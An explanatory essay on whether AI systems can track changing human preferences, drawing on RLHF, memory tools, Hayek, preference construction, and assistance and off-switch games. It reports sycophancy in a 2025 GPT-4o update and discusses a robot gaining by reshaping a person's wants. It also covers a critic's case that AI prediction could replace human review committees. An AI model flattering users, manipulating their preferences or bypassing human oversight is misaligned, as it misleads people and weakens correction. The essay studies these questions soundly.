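# Whether AI systems can keep up with changing human preferences and specifications

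## What it means to keep up with changing wants

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Most of its methods train or instruct a system to match a record of what some people wanted at some moment. But people change their minds, find out what they want by looking at results, and rewrite the rules they set. This mismatch matters more as people delegate longer stretches of work, because someone who hands over a whole design also gives up many small chances to correct it along the way.

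A preference is what a person would choose or rate higher at a given time and in a given situation. A specification is a description of what a system should do, anything from a one-line request to the rules a company publishes for its model. AI systems work largely from specifications, so they can fall behind in two ways. A preference can change without anyone updating the specification, or the system can keep following the old specification after someone has updated it.

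Suppose Ingrid, who manages a veterinary practice, asks an AI system to design and build a booking tool. In her one-line request, she asks for a calendar that shows all of the day's appointments. When she opens the first version, she changes her mind. The calendar lists appointments by the hour, but the front desk staff always need to know which vet is free, so she asks for a column for each vet. That version works for a year. Then the vets begin making home visits, which the tool can't record because it requires a room for every appointment.

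Ingrid was not careless. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks, quoted in No Fluff Just Stuff's *Silver Bullets* (2008), thought a client could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly "before trying some versions of the product". Users of AI systems behave much as he would have expected. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude from a single week. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier answers to refine the work, and the share was almost ten percentage points higher in conversations that produced something like code or a document. The figure probably overstates how common revision is, because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. A user who refines an answer may also be adding detail to what they wanted all along.

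### Four things that move

Ingrid's preferences are the hardest of the changing things to observe, because she may not have put them into words and no document changes when they do.

The project's requirements are easier to see than Ingrid's preferences. A requirement is a condition in the specification that the product must satisfy, such as "no vet has two appointments at once". Requirements can change while her preferences stay the same. An insurer may demand an extra field on every record, or the company that carries the practice's text messages may shut down. Her preferences can also change while the requirements stay the same, and then the written list describes a tool she no longer wants.

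The model's developer also writes rules for how the model should behave, and revises them. Suppose Ingrid's tool uses the model to write and send reminders. If the developer decides that the model must ask before it contacts anyone on a user's behalf, the reminders will stop going out automatically, even though nobody at the practice wanted that.

The practice also operates within a society whose norms can change. Pet owners may come to expect a notice when a machine wrote the message, though no law or contract requires one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies this slower change across a whole population. It argues that current alignment methods assume the world doesn't change, and that a system which ties users closely to their past preferences will fit them worse and worse as it does.

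The four can conflict. Ingrid may want silent, automatic reminders just as the developer's rules and her clients' expectations are shifting in the opposite direction, and a system that follows her perfectly will then fail to follow them. Anyone who says a system "keeps up" therefore needs to specify what it keeps up with.

### New wants, clearer wants and bad afternoons

Changes also differ in kind. Ingrid's request for home visits reflects a new want. She had no use for them a year earlier, so the specification was right when she wrote it. Her request for a column for each vet states an old want more clearly. She had needed to see who was free all along, but her one-line request didn't convey this. A third kind of change is a passing fluctuation. For example, after an angry phone call on a Friday afternoon, Ingrid might tell the system to switch off every reminder, then want them back by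 Monday.

When a user has a new want, the system should extend the design, keeping whatever still serves and adding what is missing. When a user states an existing want more clearly, the system should recheck its earlier work, because the clearer statement exposes a misreading that may have affected other parts of the tool. If the system also built a weekly print-out sorted by the hour, that print-out may be wrong too, although Ingrid never mentioned it. When a want only fluctuates, the system should leave the design alone or do something easily undone, such as muting reminders until Monday. A system that treats every mood as a new want will remove features that people rely on. If it instead dismisses a new want as a mood, it builds up a lag, meaning a gap between what Ingrid wants now and the system's estimate of what she wants.

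People can express all three in the same words, which makes them hard to tell apart. AI Safety Book's *Preferences* distinguishes stated preferences, which people express, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices, and idealized preferences, which people would hold with perfect information and judgment. When Ingrid clarifies an old want, her stated preference moves closer to her idealized one. In principle, a good enough assistant could have worked out the clarified want before she did by asking what she does at the front desk. If people are only learning what they want, a system can aim at the preference they will have once they have learned it, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a partial solution.

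That approach fails when the person changes. Preferences change through learning and reflection, but Tan and colleagues point out that they also change through drift, adaptation to what is available, and deliberate choice, as when someone practises an art to come to appreciate it. In those last three cases, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, so a system looking for a single "true" want will find two, held at different times. Adaptation is a problem because people also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and a system that simply follows the latest preference will follow those adaptations too.

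An experiment on kidney allocation illustrates how hard it is to tell a real change in preferences from noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in several sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six pairs that were repeated every time, and the analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' features in later sessions. If they were tired, an AI system should ignore the change, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow their later choices. The choices alone fit both explanations, and the team concluded that elicitation has to collect people's reasons as well.

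Distinguishing a real change in preference from a fluctuation matters technically because the two call for conflicting training methods. Some methods give more weight to a person's latest choices, which suits a real change but magnifies a fluctuation. Others treat inconsistent choices as noise, and would smooth away a real change. Fluctuations can also be informative. Keswani and colleagues found that participants reversed themselves more often on pairs they found difficult, so an assistant might treat repeated reversals as a sign that the person has no settled preference yet, and ask before relying on one.

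### How wants get into a model

A language model calculates its text from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set in training. The best-known way to make the weights reflect what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's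 weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors ranked answers instead of grading them for a practical reason. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, and asking which of two outputs is better copes with the inconsistency. A standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the odds of a choice to the difference between two scores:

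ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = r(A) − r(B)

Here r is the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and stands in for what people want. If r(A) exceeds r(B) by 1, the model predicts that people choose A over B about 73% of the time. The formula does not include time. Suppose people preferred A in spring and B in autumn, and the training data contain equal numbers of comparisons from each season. The best fit then gives A and B the same score, which doesn't match people's preferences in either season.

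RLHF is good at producing answers that people prefer. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and others who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But RLHF captures something narrower than "human values". Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. Developers have since added other training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the company's reward signals whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they agree with the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Training on that last signal puts written rules partly into the weights too.

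None of this training concerned Ingrid, so the model has to work out what she wants from the text it is given. This text, called the context, includes standing instructions from the developer or the maker of an application (the system prompt), Ingrid's request, and material the model reads while it works, such as the existing tool's code or her complaint about it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can alter a model's behaviour a good deal through the context, without changing its weights. The effect lasts only for that session unless something outside the model keeps a record for the next one.

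That record is memory: stored notes or past conversations that the system can read again later. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) expresses the arrangement in a formula, which in simplified form reads

output = f_θ (current input + notes retrieved from M)

where θ stands for the weights and M for the memory. A change to M alters the output only if the system retrieves the relevant note, and θ stays as it was. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the memory is a folder of files that Claude can read and edit between sessions. The documentation gives the example of a one-line edit that replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". ChatGPT's memory also has a background process that rewrites notes as time passes, which OpenAI introduced because, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* concedes, saved notes go stale.

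### What can change in seconds

An incident from April 2025 shows that some ways of changing a model's behavior are faster than others. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. On the Sunday night after the release, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours even though the old weights already existed. Producing new weights takes longer because each update requires more training. OpenAI counted five major updates in roughly the first year of GPT-4o, or about one every ten weeks.

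A user can change an AI system's context as quickly as they can type a sentence. Changing its memory is nearly as quick, but OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deletions and updates can take time to spread through the system, and that the same fact may remain in old chats, files or connected apps.

A model's weights are hard to change for two reasons. First, all its users share them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o incident, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that "a single default can't capture every preference". Second, Zhou and colleagues explain that to correct even one fact, developers must retrain the model, edit the weights directly or add a further layer of training, and that each of these can disturb unrelated abilities. So Ingrid's corrections go into context and memory. The weights still supply the default for anything her text doesn't cover,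 and if training has left the model with a habit of laying out calendars by the hour, she will have to override it every time, either directly or through her notes.

Researchers are trying to store agents' memory in model weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes TMEM, an experimental system that updates a small add-on set of weights while an agent is working. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports an attempt to move a user's whole memory from text into weights. The model did well on recent material, but its recall worsened as facts aged and it could not detect when a fact had never been recorded, so the design checks its answers against a text store. When a user's wants change, the old preference also has to be removed, and a developer cannot delete an item from a set of weights the way one deletes a line from a file. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says most working agents keep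 their memory in readable form because weights are hard to delete from, hard to inspect, and take more resources to update.

### The question

Keeping up takes more than fast storage. If Ingrid tells the system nothing about the home visits, the receptionist may start entering them under an invented "Room 9". The system first has to notice that something has changed. It then has to interpret the change, since Room 9 could be a typing error, a new consulting room or a sign that the practice now works off-site. Finally, it has to alter the design without breaking the rest. If the check against double bookings relies on rooms, allowing appointments without a room may disable that check, and one vet could then be booked in two places at once. Software engineers call this a regression, meaning a later edit breaks something that used to work.

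The question is whether AI systems can carry out all three steps for a given person, project, set of rules or society, with a tolerable lag and without a human prompting each step. A failure at any step limits how far a machine can act alone. The limit is temporary if better models, memory or testing would remove it, and permanent if it would hold for any machine, however capable, for instance because a design depends on information that does not exist until somebody has seen the design.

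Views on whether AI systems can keep up with changing wants fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that changing wants, many of which people discover only by seeing results, put a lasting limit on how autonomous machines can be. The second expects machines to adapt as fast as people change, and shares the premise of *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) that alignment is a continuing adaptation and cannot be an objective fixed once in training. The third, which has produced formal models of rewards that shift under a system's influence, holds that machines also change the wants they follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfied preferences therefore cannot show whether a system respected people or shaped what they came to want.

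## The case that changing wants limit machine autonomy

People who think that changing wants limit how far machines can act alone tend to give three reasons, often without distinguishing them. The first is that the machine can't get the knowledge it needs. The second is that some wants don't exist until a person meets a concrete option. The third is that people are entitled to decide what they want, however well a machine could guess it. The distinction matters because a reply that refutes one reason can leave the other two unanswered.

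### Access

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy by a single plan. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if a planner knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, but nobody does. That knowledge is scattered among individuals in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. Hayek's examples include the shipper who makes a living by using space on half-empty voyages and the estate agent who deals in temporary opportunities. Statistics can't give a central planner this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together items whose differences may matter a great deal to the decision.

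Hayek held that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If things went on as expected, a planner could draw up a plan once and stick to it. Because they don't, Hayek wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot", who learns of a change directly and can act on it at once. That person needs little information from elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its users see the price rise and use less of it, and most never find out why.

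The argument rests on three premises when it is applied to machines. First, good decisions depend partly on local, short-lived facts about people's circumstances and wants. Second, the people who know those facts can't pass them on fully or fast enough. Third, the machine has no other way to get them. If all three are true, a machine that acts alone will act on a coarse and outdated picture of what people want.

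Several recent writers argue that AI does not solve the problem Hayek identified. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, the stock of facts already known, from knowledge, which people produce by acting and judging in a particular setting. He grants that AI is very good at collating information but denies that it can access knowledge, some of which arises only during a transaction. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, argue that to plan an economy, an AI would have to model the relevant thoughts of everyone in it as those thoughts changed. It would also have to model every other participating AI, including how those AIs model one another.

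Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* stresses tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something isn't right when a business owner asks for a loan extension, but couldn't list the cues. A developer could train a model on video, audio and financial records of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record. According to the essay, that decision already requires the judgement the model was supposed to learn.

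Machines have already learned things people can't put into words, which is a problem for this argument. Cosmos Institute concedes that driving is an example. Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, held that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves well. This doesn't prove Polanyi wrong, because developers train such cars largely on examples of driving. They could also collect examples from a bank or a vet's front desk, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, whom the Cosmos Institute essay sets out to answer, expect sensors and language models to capture much of this knowledge. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager interprets people, and insists that the second isn't just harder. But the essay doesn't show which part of her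 interpretation leaves no trace that a camera or microphone could pick up.

The obstacle might be one of principle, or machines might just lack sensors and data. Hayek didn't claim that planning was strictly impossible. He allowed that a single mind holding all the information might reach the market's solution, and called this "just conceptually possible". Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, quotes another passage in which Hayek admits that planning by calculation is not logically contradictory, but adds that anyone who takes comfort from this has missed the real problem. Martinelli thinks the older literature never gave a clear argument for impossibility in principle, and tries to supply one. He argues that entrepreneurs generate new goals that nothing in their surroundings specifies, and in doing so uncover and update what consumers want. In his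 view, AI can't provide that kind of agency, so a planner equipped with AI would still lack it. This argument rests on what AI systems can do rather than on what planners can know, so a more capable system could refute it.

For Ingrid, most of the missing knowledge is more mundane, such as what the receptionist means by "Room 9". The system doesn't know this because nobody has connected it to the phone line or the vets' diaries, or told it that it may ask the receptionist. More sensors and data would help, but the staff may not want a machine listening to them all day.

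Hayek's remedy also leaves room for machines. He wanted decisions made close to the facts, but his argument doesn't require a human to make them. It is a strong objection to a developer who tries to fix the right behaviour for hundreds of millions of people in one set of weights, but a much weaker one to an assistant that works inside Ingrid's practice and reads the live calendar. Even with every sensor in place, that assistant would lack some knowledge because nobody has it yet.

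### Construction

The access argument assumes that Ingrid has definite wants that the system can't observe. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of research suggesting that people often have no ready-made preference to report and put one together when asked. He opens with an old story about three baseball umpires, and the research best fits the one who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

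One of the experiments took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the likely bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, the two bets pay the same:

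likely bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Each participant chose one of the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Participants chose each bet about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the likely bet put a higher price on the long shot, reversing their preference.

Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws of the earlier experiments and designed new ones to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later studies attributed most of them to people overpricing the long shot. Asking people for a price seems to draw their attention to the cash prizes, and when researchers replaced those prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

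If wants work like this, Ingrid could rank two layouts one way when an assistant asks which she prefers, and the opposite way when another asks her that same afternoon what each would be worth to her. Her preferences wouldn't have changed in between, and neither answer is obviously a mistake.

Software engineers faced a related problem long before AI assistants existed. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) called deciding precisely what to build the hardest part of building software, because "the clients do not know what they want." Clients usually don't know which questions need answers, and they find it hard to imagine a program in action. Brooks recommended rapid prototyping, in which the builder makes a rough version that performs the main functions but ignores most exceptions, so that the client can try it and find out what is wrong with the idea. Mathematical proof doesn't remove the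 need for prototypes, he argued, because even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and much of the work is finding errors in the specification.

Brooks also doubted that machines would ever generate ordinary software from a statement of the problem, as they already could in well-defined domains such as sorting. That doubt has held up poorly. His view of clients has held up better because it doesn't depend on who writes the code. A system that builds a booking tool in ten minutes can show Ingrid six versions in a morning. Each round takes less time than it did in 1986, but she still has to look at the versions and react.

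According to the construction argument, for some designs the client has no settled preference among the details until she sees a concrete version. A good design has to fit the preference she forms then, so no amount of information gathered beforehand is enough to finish it.

A Cosmos Institute essay uses the Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys in the 1970s consistently found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched one in 1979 anyway. The essay argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because the product partly created the preference. But Morita did have evidence of demand, because he had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. The story supports the claim that asking people is a poor guide to products they have never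 seen. It is weaker support for the claim that nothing could have predicted their reaction, because Morita more or less predicted it.

The best objection is that a want that forms on contact may still be easy to forecast. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they looked for them. A system with data on how thousands of people used their first booking tool may be able to predict that Ingrid will ask for a column for each vet before she knows it herself. Preferences also seem to settle with experience. Two teams of researchers eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. If experience leads people to one stable preference, perhaps a machine can aim for it directly.

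The objection succeeds against much of the argument, including much of Brooks's, because many of the things clients discover must be the same from one client to the next. But anyone who forecasts a constructed preference has to specify how it would be constructed. Suppose the system correctly predicts that Ingrid would choose layout A but put a higher price on layout B. It has two accurate forecasts and still has to decide whether to build the layout she would choose or the one she would price higher. The market experiments don't help much with that decision. Participants facing a penalty could have become consistent by changing either answer to match the other, so their eventual consistency doesn't show which answer had been theirs all along. They also became consistent by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results, which is the kind of contact people need according to the argument.

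*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a 2025 workshop draft by the philosopher Ruth Chang, proposes that AI systems should consult people in hard choices, because human values evolve partly through how people respond to such choices. In Chang's wider work, a choice is hard when the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either, so a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. Suppose Ingrid can either send vets out to treat dying animals at home or keep enough of them on site to see every emergency the same day. Neither an extra hundred pounds a month for one option nor more facts would decide it. Chang's view is that Ingrid can commit herself to one of the options, and that her commitment gives her a new reason for it.

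A machine might correctly predict that Ingrid will choose the home visits. On Chang's account, that prediction doesn't make the commitment for her. If the system builds for home visits based on that prediction, she gets the tool she would have chosen, but without making the choice herself.

Not everyone will accept that options can be on a par. If one option is always at least slightly better or the two are exactly tied, a capable enough system could find the better option or choose at random between tied ones. Even if Chang is right, such choices must be rare in the design of a booking tool, since few people form values about details like column width. The proposal supports consulting people seldom, about things that matter to them, and it depends on a system that can recognise those occasions.

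### Authority

In both arguments so far, people are useful to the machine because of what they can tell it. Researchers who study human oversight of AI often defend it in a similar way, by measuring whether people or the AI get more answers right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI model check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

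This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it might not last. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, widened the comparison to 3,957 items across eight datasets. Committees of three people were right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a combined system could in theory have done much better than the model alone. But across 260 set-ups for deciding when to trust the human answer, even the best rule for each one averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Giving people AI help also made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees answered 36.7% correctly, compared with 20.6% for those who saw a list of suggested answers from the model.

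Both studies score people against reference answers, so they measure who is better at finding an answer that already exists. Sophie Bridgers, who co-led the fact-checking study with Rishub Jain, and her colleagues have also argued for a kind of human input that wouldn't depend on such scores. They say that human values keep evolving and that people are by definition more accurate than any machine in matters of value. An AI might become good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but they think it is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new ones without asking people.

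A critic objected in the online comments that people's answers vary with context and don't always directly reveal an underlying truth. Turning them into good decisions, he argued, takes interpretation, and sometimes sophisticated interpretation. He wrote that a person may give one answer to a question but also endorse a process for settling such questions, possibly run by an AI, that would overrule that answer. He also expected AI systems to become good enough to predict human behaviour in new situations, which would defeat any argument that relies on their ignorance of people.

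Bridgers and her colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, since people can be wrong about what they value, for instance when they are rushed or the question is badly designed. They had meant that a human value has to be one that people hold, so if nobody would endorse a machine's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. They suggested ways to get closer to those conditions. A group might deliberate over a series of questions, an AI might draft rules from the answers, and the group might then criticise the draft, with the AI challenging any criticisms that contradicted what the group had said earlier.

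The critic agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but he thought trying to make them more accurate was hopeless, because their conclusions shift with how someone frames an argument or what they happen to have read. He argued that it would be better to learn an account of human values that is robust to this inconsistency. He also argued that a good enough AI could predict a committee that reviews an AI's proposals, since the committee is a physical system. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet, and nobody could manipulate its members.

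Bridgers and her colleagues replied that someone would have to check the prediction's accuracy against real people. A system might also behave well during testing but differently in use. They accepted that if the checks went well, people could contribute less afterward, though some monitoring would have to continue because values change.

This is a sensible answer, but it brings the argument back to accuracy. Each year the system passed its checks would weaken the case for asking anyone. A stronger argument doesn't depend on accuracy. A pollster who could forecast every vote would not have held an election, and a surgeon who feels sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. In both cases the answer counts because of who gives it. If Ingrid has that kind of say over her own practice, she keeps it even if she predicts herself badly or contradicts herself. If her wants were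 fixed, she could authorise the system once. Because they change, a permission she gives in spring may by autumn cover things she would no longer agree to.

The hardest objection for the firmer version is that people can give their authority away. Ingrid might tell the system to do whatever it predicts she would approve of and to stop bothering her. She would have exercised her right to decide, and the system would never ask her anything again. A defender can reply that she has to be able to withdraw the permission, and has to know enough about what the system is doing to judge whether she wants to. That is a weaker demand than regular consultation, because it lets her overrule the system but doesn't specify how often the system has to ask her.

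The claim that people are right by definition is also more convincing for wants than for values. Chang observes that a contented narcissist could correct all his factual and logical errors and still have preferences that don't reflect human values. This hardly matters for a booking tool, which exists to serve Ingrid's wants. It matters more for the rules of a model that hundreds of millions of people share, because their preferences conflict and somebody has to decide whose count.

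### Three different limits

If the access argument is sound, machines should have less autonomy for as long as they lack local knowledge. Technology may remove that limit, and every new data feed or better question to the receptionist reduces it a little. If the construction argument is sound, some kinds of work would always require contact with people, because the machine needs a reaction that nobody can have until there is something to react to. The machine could still do nearly everything alone between consultations, and good forecasts would make them less frequent.

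If the argument for authority holds, people have a right to decide that no improvement in machines could remove, even perfect prediction of what people want. Authority also has the least bearing on how much machines can do, because Ingrid could hold that right for years and find no reason to use it.

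## The case that machines can adapt as fast as people change

Optimists about adaptation can accept that Ingrid keeps changing her mind. Some think her deeper tastes stay the same, so a system that learns them can predict what she will ask for next. Others want to build machines that start out unsure what she wants and keep learning from what she does. A simpler argument is that if a machine can rebuild the booking tool in minutes, it doesn't need to foresee her next change, because it can catch up afterwards.

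### Stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people start behaving differently, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes. In their account, prices depend partly on people's time and skills.

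Stigler and Becker argued that people don't value most purchases for their own sake, but combine them with time and skill to produce the things they do value. For example, people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which the economist Alfred Marshall had treated as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker replied that listeners value the appreciation of music, and that listening builds the skill needed to produce it. Suppose a beginner needs an hour of listening to produce one unit of appreciation, and a few years later needs only half an hour. The listener may well choose more appreciation, although it matters to them exactly as much as it did before.

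Ingrid's request for home visits could work the same way. Perhaps she has always wanted to treat as many animals as she can with the vets she has, and home visits became worthwhile when more of her clients grew too old to drive. A system that knew her aim and noticed the missed appointments could have suggested home visits before she asked for them. If tastes also differ little between people, the system could learn that aim from thousands of other practices.

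The main objection to the theory that tastes are stable is that almost any behaviour can be made to fit it. Jacobs (2016) points out in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that an economist who assumes complicated enough preferences can reconcile any series of choices with stable tastes after the fact. If no visible circumstance has changed, they can appeal to an invisible one, such as a music listener's skill. Jacobs quotes Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between saying that listening makes music more relaxing and saying that it changes the taste for music. Jacobs concludes that the theory is practically irrefutable, and so no better than saying that tastes change arbitrarily.

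Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and they asked readers to judge it by its results. They criticized their opponents for using unstable tastes as a "convenient crutch" when their analysis got stuck.

Either theory becomes testable once someone states in advance what will change behaviour, and how. Models of habit do this by calculating a "habit stock" from a person's past consumption, usually giving recent consumption more weight, and using it to predict what the person will consume next. Jacobs reports that an early study of US consumer demand found habit effects for most of the commodities it covered, though some later studies of other data found none. He also cites a proof that any model of people who foresee their own habits can be rewritten so that past consumption affects their choices through prices and wealth rather than by changing their tastes.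 A system that only has to predict Ingrid's choices can therefore use either description.

The system has to predict a person's choices before she makes them. If it can only explain last year's changes, it may have found her underlying aims or just a formula flexible enough to fit those changes. The preference reversals in Slovic's casino experiment are hard to explain by stable tastes, because only the question changed.

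### Machines that are unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doesn't assume that anyone can write down what people want, whether or not it is stable. In his book *Human Compatible*, as Quanta Magazine reports, he sets out three principles for machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
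3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell and his colleagues turned these ideas into a kind of mathematical problem called an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward:

reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches the human act. Because the robot's reward is the same as the human's, the robot benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching the robot.

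In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human, and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 in total. But a robot that knows only that she prefers paperclips might then make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she is almost indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, acting as if the robot weren't there is not the best way to teach it.

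The definition describes θ as "static", so the game needs several additions before it can represent a person who changes, including a rule for how θ changes over time. The robot needs this rule to judge how quickly old evidence becomes outdated. Without it, the robot will average Ingrid's old and new choices, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

The game is also harder to solve when θ changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by showing that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the state of the world and its own probabilities for θ. Their proof relies on the human receiving her private information once, at the start. If Ingrid learns something new about her wants every month, the proof as it stands doesn't cover her case.

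Finally, somebody has to decide which changes the robot should follow. Russell told Quanta Magazine that the two main challenges for his approach are that people's preferences change and that people behave too irrationally for a machine to infer their preferences easily. He suggests that robots could learn people's "meta-preferences", or preferences about which ways of changing are acceptable. Ingrid might be glad to change her mind after a month at the front desk, but object if an assistant wore her down with reminders. The robot may also gain by making her easier to please if its actions can change θ.

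Progress on solving these games has been slow even when θ stays fixed. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which proposes a more scalable method, notes that earlier work handled about ten or fewer reward parameters in small grid worlds, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over the robot's beliefs still takes too much computation to do while the robot is working. That paper's method gives exact solutions for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step.

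*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies assistance games that the human and the assistant play repeatedly. Its algorithms eventually earn at least about 63% of the reward of the best joint policy, and it proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. But that best policy is a single policy chosen in hindsight for the whole period. If Ingrid's wants changed in June, the best single policy for the year might not suit her in either half, and an algorithm could match it without adapting to the change.

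### When it pays to ask

Russell's second principle gives a machine a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a game in which a robot has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human, who can approve the action or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0.

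Suppose the system is considering whether to merge two of the practice's calendars. Its estimate of the value to Ingrid follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. If it acts at once, the average result is 1. If it asks, and Ingrid judges correctly, she will approve the merger when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Every harmful outcome becomes a zero, so on average she gains

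E[max(U, 0)] − 1 = Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ) − 1

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.

| Standard deviation (σ) | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |

When σ is 0.5, asking Ingrid is almost pointless because she will nearly always say yes. When σ is 2, she will stop the action nearly a third of the time, and some of the mistakes she prevents would be large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to someone who judges correctly, and always gains if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. They leave out the downside of interrupting her.

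The game happens only once, and the paper leaves repeated decisions to future work. Still, the game supports an inference about changing wants that the paper doesn't draw. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that "Nature" picks the value of U at the start and only the human sees it. If the human's wants change over time, it is as if Nature keeps picking new values of U.

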